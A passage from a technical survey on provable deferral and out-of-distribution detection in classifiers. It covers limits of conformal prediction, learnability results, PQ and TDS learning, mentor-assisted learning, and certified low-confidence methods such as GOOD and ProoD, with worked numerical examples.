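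The box can still describe the data well, because that depends on probability mass rather than volume. If an input has 100 independent coordinates, each with a standard normal distribution, a ball of radius 12 around the centre holds about 99.7% of the data. Its bounding box has vastly more volume but can add at most the remaining 0.3%. A ball of radius 5 around the centre, where the density is highest, holds less than one input in a trillion, because a typical input is about 10 from the centre. A box can also be too small. One that extends three standard deviations either side of the mean in each coordinate excludes 24% of ordinary inputs in 100 dimensions and 93% in 1,000.

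The region's mass also depends on the distribution of inputs. The thermometers almost never produce (2, −2) while both work, but may produce it often after one breaks. We can use a sample from the working machine to bound the region's mass under normal operation, but we can't learn from it how often faults will occur or what readings they will give.

### A guarantee at every input

Conformal prediction is the standard way to get a guarantee from samples without assuming a form for the distribution. In the simplest version in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026), one fits a model to half of the labelled data and measures its errors on the other half. For 95% coverage, one takes roughly the 95th percentile of those errors, q, and predicts that the true value for a new input lies within q of the model's prediction. If the new case comes from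 the same distribution as the data, this interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time, however poor the model. More general versions return larger sets for harder inputs, and a system could defer wherever the set is too large.

The 95% coverage guarantee holds on average over the population. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, point out that a doctor's prediction intervals could meet it while being wrong for every patient under 25, as long as coverage for older patients was above 95%. A designer would prefer 95% coverage at each x.

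Barber and colleagues restate a theorem, due to Vovk and to Lei and Wasserman, that if a method guarantees coverage at almost every x for every distribution, its intervals have infinite expected length at almost every x whose individual probability is zero. This is because a finite sample from a continuous distribution almost never contains x itself. One could change the true values in a tiny neighbourhood of x, and the sample would almost certainly look the same. The method must cover the changed value too, however extreme, so no finite interval suffices.

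The same argument works for classification, where the method returns a set of labels. At almost every such x, each label must be in the set with probability at least 95%. With ten labels, the expected number left out is then at most 0.5. A set with one label leaves out nine, so its probability is at most 0.5/9, or 5.6%. A system that acts only when one label remains would therefore defer at least 94% of the time.

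Asking for coverage on groups instead of individual inputs helps less than one might hope. Barber and colleagues consider requiring 95% coverage on every group that makes up at least a fraction δ of the population. A crude way to achieve this is to require overall coverage of 1 − 0.05δ, so that even if all the errors fell in one such group, its error rate would be at most 5%. For δ = 0.1, that means 99.5% overall coverage. They prove that no method can produce substantially shorter intervals.

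The proof starts from a large pool of cases drawn from the true distribution. Since no two cases share the same x, listing inputs is enough to pick out the cases with the most extreme outcomes. If the pool is large enough, a sample from it is indistinguishable from a sample from the original distribution. Within the pool, the extreme cases form a legitimate group of inputs, so the method has to cover them at the full 95% rate, which forces its intervals to be wide.

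How much this lengthens the intervals depends on the distribution of errors. If the errors are normal with constant spread, the intervals for δ = 0.1 are about 43% longer than ordinary 95% intervals. For groups as rare as one in a thousand, they are about twice as long, and the crude method needs nearly 20,000 calibration cases before its intervals are finite. The increase in length is larger when the errors have heavier tails.

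Restricting the groups can give better results. The relevant measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a collection of sets can split in every possible way. For balls in d dimensions it is d + 1. Barber and colleagues give a method that works well when the VC dimension is small compared with δn/log² n, where n is the number of calibration cases. They also prove that the earlier limit applies again when the VC dimension is at least 2m + 2, where m is the number of all labelled cases, under a slightly stronger requirement that also covers samples whose members are not independent. VGGNet16 takes images of 150,528 values, so for all balls in that space the limit applies with up to 75,263 labelled images.

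A short list of groups fixed in advance, such as age bands, has a low VC dimension and avoids this problem, but a designer who chooses such a list is drawing regions by hand again. Even then, coverage applies only to cases from the training distribution. "Almost every x" excludes any set of inputs with probability zero under that distribution, and entirely unfamiliar inputs are such a set.

### Learning what is unfamiliar from familiar inputs

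Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask whether a learner can find a good OOD detector without seeing any OOD inputs. The learner receives n labelled examples from the familiar distribution. After training, a fraction α of inputs comes from some other distribution. The learner's risk is its average loss from misclassifying familiar inputs, rejecting them, or accepting unfamiliar ones. Detection is learnable over a family of such situations if one algorithm approaches the lowest achievable risk in each as n grows, at a rate that does not depend on the situation.

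Fang and colleagues prove that if the family includes every pair of distributions, detection is not learnable for any set of candidate rules that offers a real choice between accepting and rejecting. The problem is easiest to see when the two distributions overlap. Suppose familiar inputs follow N(0, 1), unfamiliar ones follow N(2, 1), and each mistake adds a loss of 1. If half of all inputs are unfamiliar, the best rule rejects everything above 1 and has a risk of 16%. If only 1% are unfamiliar, the best rule rejects everything above 3.30 and has a risk of about 1%. The training data are the same in both cases, so the learner must use one threshold for both. A threshold of 1 gives a risk of 16% in the second case, and a threshold of 3.30 gives 45% in the first.

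Fang and colleagues turn this observation into a necessary condition. The lowest risk on a mixture must equal (1 − α) times the lowest risk on familiar inputs plus α times the lowest risk on unfamiliar inputs. In the example, accepting everything has no risk on familiar inputs, and rejecting everything has none on unfamiliar inputs. No single rule achieves both, so the condition fails.

Removing the overlap doesn't guarantee that detection is learnable. Fang and colleagues prove that, for fully connected ReLU networks and for detectors that threshold a network's softmax confidence, detection over all non-overlapping pairs is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, since there are about 10^362,508 possible images of VGGNet16's input size. But with one known class, the candidate rules must include almost every possible function on those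 images, which is more than any practical network can represent.

Their positive results require more knowledge of the unfamiliar inputs. In one, the designer supplies a reference measure µ with finite total mass. The equal mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs must have a density relative to µ between 1/b and b for some constant b, so unfamiliar inputs must occur wherever µ has mass and familiar inputs are absent. Detection is learnable if, in addition, some candidate rule makes no errors and the set of candidates is not too complex. The designer has to guess µ, as with the reference distribution in Steinwart and colleagues' definition of an anomaly.

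*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) recovers more positive results by relaxing the definition of learnability. Under uniform learnability, a sample size fixed in advance must be enough for every situation in the family. Under non-uniform learnability, the algorithm may keep sampling as long as it eventually stops, and nobody can say beforehand how many samples it will need.

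Even this weaker goal cannot be achieved if the designer assumes only that familiar and unfamiliar inputs never coincide. Any finite sample is consistent with some situations in which a given unsampled input is familiar and others in which it is unfamiliar. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that every algorithm has an expected risk of at least α(1 − α) in some situation. When α = 0.1, this lower bound is 0.09, compared with a risk of 0.1 for accepting every input. Their proof also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable whenever some candidate rule is perfect and the set of candidates is simple enough for ordinary supervised learning. The counterexample uses rules that each accept every number between 0 and 1 except a single point, a set with a VC dimension of only 1.

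Stronger assumptions help, as the table shows. All of them include the assumption that the two kinds of input never coincide.

| Added assumption | Rule | Sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar inputs are more than τ from all familiar ones | Accept inputs within τ of a training input | No advance bound, unless the familiar region has a known maximum diameter |
| The density of familiar inputs, or of unfamiliar ones, varies smoothly, with known constants | Accept where the estimated density is high, or accept small balls around training inputs | The same |
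| The familiar inputs fill a convex region and have a density | Accept the convex hull of the training inputs | No advance bound, even with a known maximum diameter |

The first rule produces norm balls, which verifiers can take as input. If the assumption about τ is correct, the rule never accepts an unfamiliar input, but it may reject familiar ones that the balls don't cover. The number of balls needed can grow quickly with dimension. Covering a cube with sides of 10τ takes at least 32 balls in 2 dimensions and at least 3.9 billion in 10. Real data may need far fewer because they rarely fill a cube. The designer can measure how well the balls cover familiar inputs, but can't estimate τ from training data, because τ is a distance to inputs that the data don't contain.

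The convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains the training inputs, is a polytope and would correctly exclude the thermometer reading (2, −2). But it can fail badly. If nearly all familiar inputs lie on the edge of a circle, the hull of any finite sample cuts across the inside and misses almost all of them, which is why Garov and Chaudhuri also require a density. The familiar region also may not be convex. If healthy and sick patients form two distant clusters, the hull wrongly includes the empty space between them.

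### Using unlabelled inputs from deployment

Some of the missing information becomes available once the system is in use. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) lets a learner see unlabelled deployment inputs before it decides where to abstain. In this setting, called PQ learning after the training distribution P and the deployment distribution Q, the learner receives n labelled inputs from P and n unlabelled inputs from Q. It returns a classifier h and a set S of inputs on which to act.

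With high probability, the learner must rarely defer on inputs from P and rarely act on an input from Q and get it wrong. Its deferrals on Q have no fixed limit, because Q might consist entirely of unfamiliar inputs. The deferral rate under Q is at most the rate under P plus the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference between the probabilities P and Q assign to any event. If P and Q do not overlap, this distance is 1, and the bound allows the system to defer on every input from Q.

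Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows for an error parameter ε:

1. Fit h to the labelled training data.
2. Look for a classifier c that agrees with h on every training input but disagrees with it on many deployment inputs that the system still accepts. "Many" means more than a fraction ε of the whole deployment sample.
3. If such a c exists, defer wherever c and h disagree and go back to step 2.
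4. If none exists, stop.

Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the sample, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. The guarantee assumes that the true labelling rule f is the same in training and deployment and belongs to the class of classifiers the algorithm searches. Since f agrees with h on the training data, it is always a candidate for c. If h acted and was wrong on more than a fraction ε of the deployment sample, the search would find f or another candidate at least as good, and the algorithm would continue. Rejectron also never rejects a training input, so with enough data it seldom rejects new inputs from P.

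For example, suppose each classifier in the class labels one interval of readings "abnormal" and the rest "normal". The training data are 1,000 normal readings between 0 and 10, and h labels everything normal. The deployment sample has 1,000 readings, of which 60 lie between 20 and 21 and the rest are spread like the training data. With ε = 0.05, the classifier that labels 20 to 21 abnormal agrees with h on all the training data and disagrees on 6% of the deployment sample, so the system defers on those 60 readings. If only 40 readings were in that range, the disagreement would be 4% and the system would act on them. So whether a reading of 20.5 is in the deferral region depends on how many similar readings arrive with it.

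This dependence is deliberate. If a system fixes its deferral region before deployment, an adversary can search for one input on which it acts and is wrong, then submit that input repeatedly. Goldwasser and colleagues simulated this attack with handwritten letters. They also trained on lower-case letters and tested on a mix of lower-case letters and capitals. A version of their algorithm that does not use labels remained highly accurate on the letters it accepted, and most of the letters it rejected were adversarial copies or capitals.

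The amount of data needed grows with the VC dimension of the class. Intervals have a VC dimension of 2. For them, with a million inputs of each kind, Goldwasser and colleagues' main theorem guarantees with 95% probability an error rate under Q of at most 3.1% and a deferral rate under P of at most 1.5%. With a thousand of each, it guarantees only that the error rate is at most 79%. For a class with a VC dimension of one million, guaranteeing at most 20% error and 10% deferral requires about 20 billion inputs of each kind. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that, for some classes, no algorithm can improve on this rate of growth by more than logarithmic factors.

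If the classifiers are neural networks, a verifier could check whether some c disagrees with h at every point of a given box. A proof of this would show that the system defers throughout the box. But the bound on errors comes from the sample of Q, so it does not apply to a later deployment distribution unless the learner receives a new sample.

### Certifying a whole test sample or refusing it

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, study a coarser decision, whether to accept or refuse a whole test distribution. In their model, TDS learning, the learner makes this decision after examining labelled training data and an unlabelled test sample. With high probability, any classifier it returns after accepting must have low error on the test distribution. The learner may refuse after even a small shift, but it must accept with high probability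 when the training and test distributions are identical, which rules out a learner that always refuses.

Their main method compares moments, which are averages of products of the inputs such as x₁, x₁x₂ or x₁²x₃. The learner refuses if any moment up to degree k differs too much between the test sample and the training distribution. Otherwise it fits a polynomial of degree k to the training data and classifies inputs by the polynomial's sign. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so if the moments match to high enough degree, the average squared difference is about the same on both distributions. So when polynomials approximate the true rule closely enough from above and below, low training error implies low error on the test distribution.

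The method makes no assumptions about the test distribution but strong ones about the training distribution. For general half-spaces, which divide the inputs with a flat boundary, Klivans and colleagues assume that training inputs follow a standard normal distribution or take values of ±1 uniformly. The test can also require a lot of computation, since 100 input variables have about 4.6 million products of degree 4 or less. For convex sets under a normal training distribution, any TDS learner needs time exponential in the number of input variables, though ordinary learning is faster.

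*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, May 2026) proves that deciding whether to refuse a whole sample (TDS learning) is computationally equivalent to deciding which inputs to reject (PQ learning) when the learner must work for every training distribution. An earlier result had shown that a PQ learner can serve as a TDS learner. The new proof converts a TDS learner into a PQ learner with only a polynomial increase in running time and data.

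The conversion uses the refusals. Suppose the TDS learner accepts a sample of m training inputs but tends to refuse m test inputs. If one replaces the training inputs with test inputs one at a time, the acceptance rate must drop noticeably at some step. That step gives a weak test of whether a single input came from training or deployment, with an advantage over guessing on the order of 1/m. The algorithm then combines many weak tests to divide the input space into regions of three kinds:

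- Where the TDS learner accepts, the system acts on its classifier.
- Where nearly all the probability comes from the test distribution, the system defers.
- Where nearly all of it comes from the training distribution, the system acts, and any errors matter little because few test inputs land there.

How an input is treated therefore still depends on how common training inputs are around it relative to test inputs. PQ learning of half-spaces without assumptions on the training distribution is at least as hard as a long-standing open problem in learning theory, and by the equivalence, so is TDS learning of half-spaces.

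Klivans, Patel and colleagues find a way around this when the learner can ask for the labels of inputs that it chooses. Suppose the true rule is the sign of w·x, where w and x both have length 1. For a chosen margin γ, the learner can ask enough questions to find an estimate ŵ within γ/3 of w. For any x, ŵ·x and w·x then differ by at most γ/3, so a system that acts only when |ŵ·x| ≥ 2γ/3 is right on every input where it acts. The deferral region is the slab |ŵ·x| < 2γ/3, which two linear inequalities describe. Many training inputs may lie inside this slab, so the full algorithm rescales the remaining inputs and repeats the process until it defers on only a small fraction of the training distribution.

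This guarantee holds for each input and requires no sample from deployment. It does require a correct assumption about the form of the true rule and someone who can label any input the learner queries. Assuming a half-space may be reasonable when the inputs are a few measurements, but not when they are pixels.

### Asking for help when an input is far from past ones

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor what to do as each input arrives. The agent's payoff at each step is its probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, so the product of the payoffs is its chance of surviving the whole run. Regret is the mentor's chance of surviving the run minus the agent's. The aim is for regret to approach zero as runs get longer, while the agent asks for help on a shrinking share of steps.

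Their main assumption, local generalization, is that advice for one input is nearly as good for similar inputs. Formally, if the agent receives x but takes the mentor's action for another input x′, its payoff differs from the mentor's payoff at x by at most L‖x − x′‖ for some constant L.

Even with this assumption, Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent that asks on a vanishing share of steps has regret close to 1 in the worst case. They divide the inputs between 0 and 1 into many short sections, each with its own correct action, so advice in one section doesn't help in another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and L = 1. A wrong action lowers the chance of surviving that step by 0.000025 on average. An agent that asks 1,000 times learns the correct action in at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the others. It guesses wrong at least about 450,000 times,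 so its chance of survival is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor always survives.

The theorem holds even if the agent knows L and the complete list of future inputs in advance. The agent then knows the input distribution but still doesn't know the correct action in sections where it hasn't asked.

The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy comes from a known and sufficiently simple class. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm keeps a weight on each candidate policy, lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor's answers, and proposes an action from a policy chosen according to the weights. Before acting, the agent finds the nearest past input for which the mentor recommended the same action. If that input is farther away than a set radius, the agent asks the mentor. The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the radius limits how much harm each one does.

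An adversary may choose the inputs if the policy class has finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter requirement than finite VC dimension. If only the VC dimension is finite, the input distribution at each step must not concentrate too heavily on any small set of inputs. The agent does not need to estimate this distribution.

As the number of input dimensions n grows, the regret shrinks more slowly and the agent asks more questions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, over T steps the regret shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). For a million steps, this suggests the agent asks on about 10% of them with one input dimension and 72% with ten.

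If a designer stopped the learning and kept the list of past answers, the agent would ask whenever its proposed action had no matching answer within the radius. The inputs on which it acts would lie in a finite union of balls around recorded inputs. For each of these inputs, local generalization guarantees that repeating the mentor's recorded action lowers the payoff by at most L times the radius. With the radius that Plaut and colleagues choose for a million steps, and L = 1, this bound is 0.0001 in one dimension but 0.27 in ten. L also has to hold for every pair of inputs, including inputs the agent has never seen, so no list of past answers can confirm it.

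## Proving low confidence in balls around known outliers

A robustness query starts from an image that a person has labelled. A deferral query can start the same way if someone supplies images that the network should not classify. The procedure has three steps:

1. Choose an outlier dataset, a collection of images that belong to none of the network's classes.
2. Put an l-infinity ball of radius ε around each image.
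3. Prove that the network's confidence stays low everywhere in each ball.

Using a ball is justified for the same reason as in robustness work. If a network should defer on a photograph of a chimpanzee, it should also defer on any copy that looks identical.

A network can have low confidence on a known outlier but high confidence on a nearly identical image, so testing the outliers alone doesn't prove that confidence is low around them. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, give an example using outlier exposure, a common training method that gives a network low confidence on outlier images. They trained a network this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as dogs and trucks. It had low confidence on a photograph of a chimpanzee but high confidence on a copy in which no pixel value differed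 by more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. All the images within that distance of the photograph form a ball around it. For one of their own networks, they prove that confidence stays below 22.7% throughout this ball, where 10% is the minimum possible with ten classes.

### Interval bound propagation

Their proofs use interval bound propagation, which carries a lower limit l and an upper limit u for every value through the network. A linear layer computes z = Wx + b. Write W⁺ for the matrix W with its negative entries set to zero, and W⁻ for W with its positive entries set to zero. The limits after the layer are

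upper: W⁺u + W⁻l + b

lower: W⁺l + W⁻u + b.

A positive weight contributes most when its input is largest, and a negative weight when its input is smallest. ReLU never decreases, so applying it to both limits gives the limits on the next layer's inputs.

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two classes:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

f₁ = 2h₁ + h₂ − 1, f₂ = h₁ − h₂.

Suppose the outlier is the point (0.5, 0.5) and ε is 0.1, so each input lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Then x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and x₁ − x₂ between −0.2 and 0.2. After the ReLUs, h₁ lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and h₂ between 0 and 0.2. The logit f₁ then lies between 0.6 and 1.6, and f₂ between 0.6 and 1.2.

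Confidence depends only on the gaps between logits. Subtracting the lowest f₂ from the highest f₁ gives a gap of at most 1.0. Bitterwolf and colleagues get a smaller bound by subtracting the formulas before inserting the limits:

f₁ − f₂ = h₁ + 2h₂ − 1 ≤ 1.2 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.6.

This bound is tighter because h₁ appears in both logits and must have the same value in each. In the opposite direction, f₂ − f₁ is at most 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

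To turn such gaps into a limit on confidence, write the softmax probability of class k as 1 / Σ e^−(f_k − f_j), where the sum runs over all classes j. If U_kj is a proved upper bound on f_k − f_j throughout the ball, with U_kk = 0, then

confidence ≤ the largest value, over classes k, of 1 / Σ e^(−U_kj).

In the example, class 1 gives 1 / (1 + e^−0.6) = 64.6% and class 2 gives 55.0%, so the proved ceiling is 64.6%.

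The network's highest confidence in the ball is 59.9%, at (0.6, 0.4), where the gap is 0.4. The proved upper bound is higher because interval bound propagation treats h₁ and h₂ as if they could reach their maxima together. They can't, because h₁ = 1.2 requires x₂ = 0.6 and h₂ = 0.2 requires x₂ = 0.4. A system that defers when confidence is at most 60% therefore defers throughout the ball, but interval bound propagation can't prove this, though it can for a threshold of 65%.

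The overestimate tends to grow with depth. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes the first layer's box by its centre and its width, which is proportional to ε times the absolute values of the weights. Later layers widen the intervals in the same way, even where the true effects would cancel. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) ranks interval bound propagation as the fastest and loosest of the main bounding methods. Speed matters because the training methods below recompute the bounds for every outlier they use. For designers worried about bugs in the bounding code, *TorchLean* (2026) implements the method in Lean, a system for machine-checked proofs, and also checks bounds that other verifiers produce.

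### Training a network so that the proof succeeds

For an ordinarily trained image classifier, the proved ceiling is usually 100%. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore train the network to lower it, a method they call GOOD, for Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection. Their training loss is

classification loss on normal images + κ × average over outliers of log(U²/2 + 1),

where U is the largest of the bounds U_kj over the outlier's ball and κ sets the weight of the second term. Minimising the confidence ceiling directly failed numerically, because the bounds are enormous at the start of training. The logarithm keeps them manageable: a U of 1,000 adds a loss of 13, and a U of 0.6 adds 0.17. Using only the largest gap is cruder than using all of them. It limits confidence to e^U/K for K classes, which in the two-neuron example is 91% instead of 64.6%.

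Even with this loss, Bitterwolf and colleagues had to increase ε and κ gradually. On harder datasets, applying the full outlier term at once made the network assign equal probability to every class on every input.

The outliers used to train GOOD were 50 million photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection organised by nouns. Some resemble the normal images so closely that forcing low confidence on them also lowers confidence on normal images. The quantile variant of GOOD relaxes the requirement for such cases. GOOD80 ranks the 128 outliers in each batch by their loss over the ball. It requires low confidence throughout the ball for the 102 with the lowest loss, and only at the image itself for the other 26. GOOD100 requires low confidence throughout the ball for all 128.

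Bitterwolf and colleagues report three versions of AUC (also called AUROC), all with the network's confidence as the score. Ordinary AUC uses the confidence on each unmodified outlier. AUC under attack uses the highest confidence that a search finds inside the ball around each outlier. Guaranteed AUC uses the proved upper bound on confidence in that ball. The true worst-case AUC lies between the last two. The table gives some of the 2020 results, in percent except for the radius.

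| Normal images | Outliers | Radius | Training | Accuracy | AUC | AUC under attack | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Handwritten letters | 0.3 | GOOD100 | 98.7 | 99.0 | 53.8 | 3.3 |
| MNIST | Clothing | 0.3 | GOOD100 | 98.7 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 78.0 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | GOOD100 | 96.3 | 99.7 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | Outlier exposure | 90.7 | 92.4 | 11.0 | 0.0 |
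| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | GOOD80 | 90.1 | 85.6 | 48.2 | 42.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | GOOD100 | 90.1 | 70.0 | 54.7 | 54.2 |

CIFAR-100 contains photographs of the same size as CIFAR-10 in 100 other classes. On this pair, extending the ball requirement from 80% of the outliers to all of them raised guaranteed AUC by 12 points and lowered ordinary AUC by 16. The resulting network, GOOD100, was worse at separating unaltered images than a network with no outlier training, which had an ordinary AUC of 84.3.

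### How a guaranteed AUC can fall below 50

An AUC of 50 means chance performance when both groups are scored the same way. Guaranteed AUC scores them differently, using the actual confidence for each normal image and the worst-case upper bound on confidence for each outlier.

Suppose four normal images have confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and two outliers each have a confidence of 0.2. Every normal image has higher confidence than every outlier, so ordinary AUC is 100%. Now suppose the proved ceilings on confidence around the outliers are 0.65 and 0.95. Three normal images exceed the first ceiling and none exceeds the second, so 3 of the 8 pairs are guaranteed to be ranked correctly, and guaranteed AUC is 37.5%.

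GOOD80 on CIFAR-10 shows the same pattern. Its mean confidence was 64.1% on normal images and 23.1% on CIFAR-100 images, but the proved upper bound on its confidence around the CIFAR-100 images averaged 64.4%.

A low proved AUC can come from a weak network or a loose proof, and the AUC under attack helps to tell which. For GOOD80 on CIFAR-100, the worst-case AUC lies between 42.3 and 48.2, with some uncertainty because the attacks used only 1,000 images. The range is narrow, so an exact verifier would add little. For the letters, the range is 3.3 to 53.8. The digit network's mean confidence on letters was only 27.1%, but the mean proved upper bound was 99.2%, so for most letters the proof excludes almost nothing.

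### A separate discriminator

GOOD works only with fairly shallow networks, and its 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 was already low for 2020. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoid this cost by splitting the work between two networks, in a system they call ProoD. A small discriminator estimates i(x), the probability that the input is in-distribution. An ordinary classifier estimates c_y(x), the probability of class y if it is. With K classes, the combined output is

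p_y(x) = i(x) · c_y(x) + (1 − i(x)) / K.

When i(x) is near 0, every class gets a probability near 1/K, whatever the classifier's output. Since c_y(x) is at most 1, confidence anywhere in a ball is at most

1/K + (1 − 1/K) × (the largest i(x) in the ball).

If there are ten classes and the verifier proves that i(x) stays below 0.2, confidence stays below 0.28. The verifier has to bound one output of the discriminator instead of the gaps between every pair of logits. It does not need to analyse the classifier, which can have any architecture.

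ProoD reached 95.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the same as outlier exposure. With house numbers as outliers and a radius of 0.01, its AUC was 98.3 and its guaranteed AUC was 53.3. On larger photographs of nine types of animal, the guaranteed AUC was 57.5 against flowers. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, the guaranteed AUC was 17.3. The guaranteed AUC and the AUC under attack differed by at most 1.4 points on every outlier set, so a tighter verifier could raise the guaranteed AUC only slightly.

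These figures also depend on how common Meinke and colleagues assume outliers to be. They train the discriminator as if half of all inputs were outliers, which makes i(x) low in general. To recover ordinary performance, they then add a constant to the discriminator's logit (3 for CIFAR-10). If the discriminator is accurate, this corresponds to assuming about one outlier in 21 inputs, because the odds rise by a factor of e³ ≈ 20. The shift raises a proved ceiling of 0.05 on i(x) to 0.51, and the ceiling on confidence from 14.5% to 56%. Whether the system provably defers in a given ball therefore depends partly on a guess about how common outliers are.

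ProoD also addresses high confidence far from the data. Meinke and colleagues force the weights in the discriminator's last layer to be negative. They prove that confidence then tends to 1/K along any outward ray that meets a certain condition. The condition held in every case they checked.

A deployed system needs a threshold for deferral, and a high guaranteed AUC doesn't determine where to set it. Meinke and colleagues also tested a threshold that accepts 95% of normal images. No method available in 2021, including ProoD, gave a non-trivial bound on the share of outliers that an adversary could get accepted at that threshold.

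### Random networks and random noise

Some networks produce random outputs. A Bayesian neural network draws its weights from a distribution, and a dropout network switches off random neurons. Both average their predictions over many draws. In *Make Sure You're Unsure* (2021), Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues extend the outlier query to such networks and to random noise on the input. They check whether the expected probability of each class stays below a limit for every noise distribution in a given family.

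The method generalises Lagrange multipliers, which turn a constraint into a term added to the quantity being maximised. Berrada and colleagues use functions as multipliers instead of fixed numbers. For example, suppose noise ω lies between −1 and 1, has mean zero and passes through one ReLU. The range alone shows only that the expected output is at most 1. Because the mean is zero, subtracting θω for any number θ leaves the expectation unchanged:

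E[ReLU(ω)] = E[ReLU(ω) − θω] ≤ the largest value of ReLU(ω) − θω.

With θ = 1/2 the right-hand side is 1/2. This bound is tight, because noise that equals −1 or 1 with equal probability reaches it.

In a deep network, one such function per layer splits a hard maximisation into a smaller one for each layer. Every choice of functions gives a valid bound, so the algorithm can search for functions that make the bound small. For queries about expected values, the best functions make the bound exact, but finding them is intractable in general. Berrada and colleagues therefore use simple functions, either linear or linear plus an exponential.

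With linear functions, they raised guaranteed AUC from 0 to 29.5 for a dropout network trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as outliers. The network had not been trained to be verifiable. The radius was only 0.001, a tenth of GOOD's. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, those in an 8-bit image can change only in steps of about 0.004, so the only 8-bit image in each ball is its centre.

For a digit classifier with random noise of at most 0.04 per pixel, guaranteed AUC was 5.4 with ordinary bound propagation and 5.6 with linear functions. Adding the exponential, which uses a condition on the tails of the noise, raised it to 23.2. Any mean-zero noise within ±0.04 already satisfies the condition Berrada and colleagues chose, so the improvement relies heavily on another assumption, that the noise in each pixel is independent. A change in lighting alters many pixels together, so the certificate doesn't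 cover it. They warn that an inaccurate model of the uncertainty can make a system look more reliable than it is.

### Later methods

*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) criticized the small radii, arguing that certified methods such as GOOD and ProoD could not compete with adversarially trained ones at a radius of 8/255, or about 0.03. Adversarial training uses attacks instead of proofs, so its results hold only against the attacks someone has tried.

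*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth et al., 2023) replaces interval bounds with randomized smoothing, which averages a classifier's output over many noisy copies of the input. Averaging limits how fast the output can change: if the noise has standard deviation σ, moving the input by a distance r raises any class probability by at most 0.80 r/σ. For example, with σ = 0.25, if the smoothed classifier's confidence on an outlier is 0.2, its confidence on any input within a distance of 0.1 is at most 0.52.

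Their main theorem is less useful for deferral because it applies only when the top class has a probability p above 1/2. It also fixes the radius as a function of p, and its ceiling exceeds 100% when p is above about 0.66. They acknowledge that the guarantee covers the smoothed classifier, not the original, and that in practice it holds only with high probability because it relies on an average estimated from samples.

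*Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (Atienza, Labreuche and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that doesn't need an outlier dataset. The classifier abstains when an input's features lie unusually far from the training examples of the class it predicts. Atienza and colleagues use extreme value theory, the statistics of rare maxima and minima, to decide what is unusual. The guarantee concerns altered training images. Suppose the classifier abstains beyond a feature distance of 4, training images of different classes lie at least 10 apart, and features move at most 20 times as far as the input. To get a wrong answer, an attacker must then move the features by at least 6, which means changing the image by at least 0.3. The guarantee is probabilistic because the minimum distance between classes, 10 in this example, comes from a fitted distribution. The method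 provably rejects novel inputs only in the sense that it defines "out-of-distribution" as far from the training examples, and Atienza and colleagues point out that no definition is universally accepted.

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) certifies refusal around normal images instead of outliers. It proves that a detector refuses every successful attack within a given radius of a normal image, if one knows exactly how fast the network's output can change.

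Other recent detectors resist attacks in experiments but offer no proof of robustness. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, score an input by the median of a detector's scores on noisy copies and by how much those scores vary. They report gains of up to 40 AUROC points over earlier methods under attack. *HALO* (2025) trains for accuracy, detection and robustness together, and finds that robust detectors, including its own, still struggle on larger and more complex datasets.

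### What "near a known outlier" specifies

GOOD and ProoD prove that confidence is low throughout each ball, but the reason to defer there comes from the centre image. That image counts as an outlier because someone put it in an outlier dataset, usually based on its source. This is weaker evidence than a person's label on a robustness benchmark, because nobody inspects every image in a dataset of 50 million photographs.

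GOOD takes its outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images. Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the CIFAR-10 images, but other photographs of the same ten classes remained, so the training loss required low confidence on some dogs and trucks. Mean confidence on normal images fell from 81% when the loss included no balls to 53% when it included balls around 95% of the outliers. The quantile variant reduces the damage by exempting the images on which low confidence is hardest to prove. But where the requirement applies then depends on the network's current bounds. An unfamiliar object that the network confuses with a dog gets the same exemption as a real dog, even though deferral matters there.

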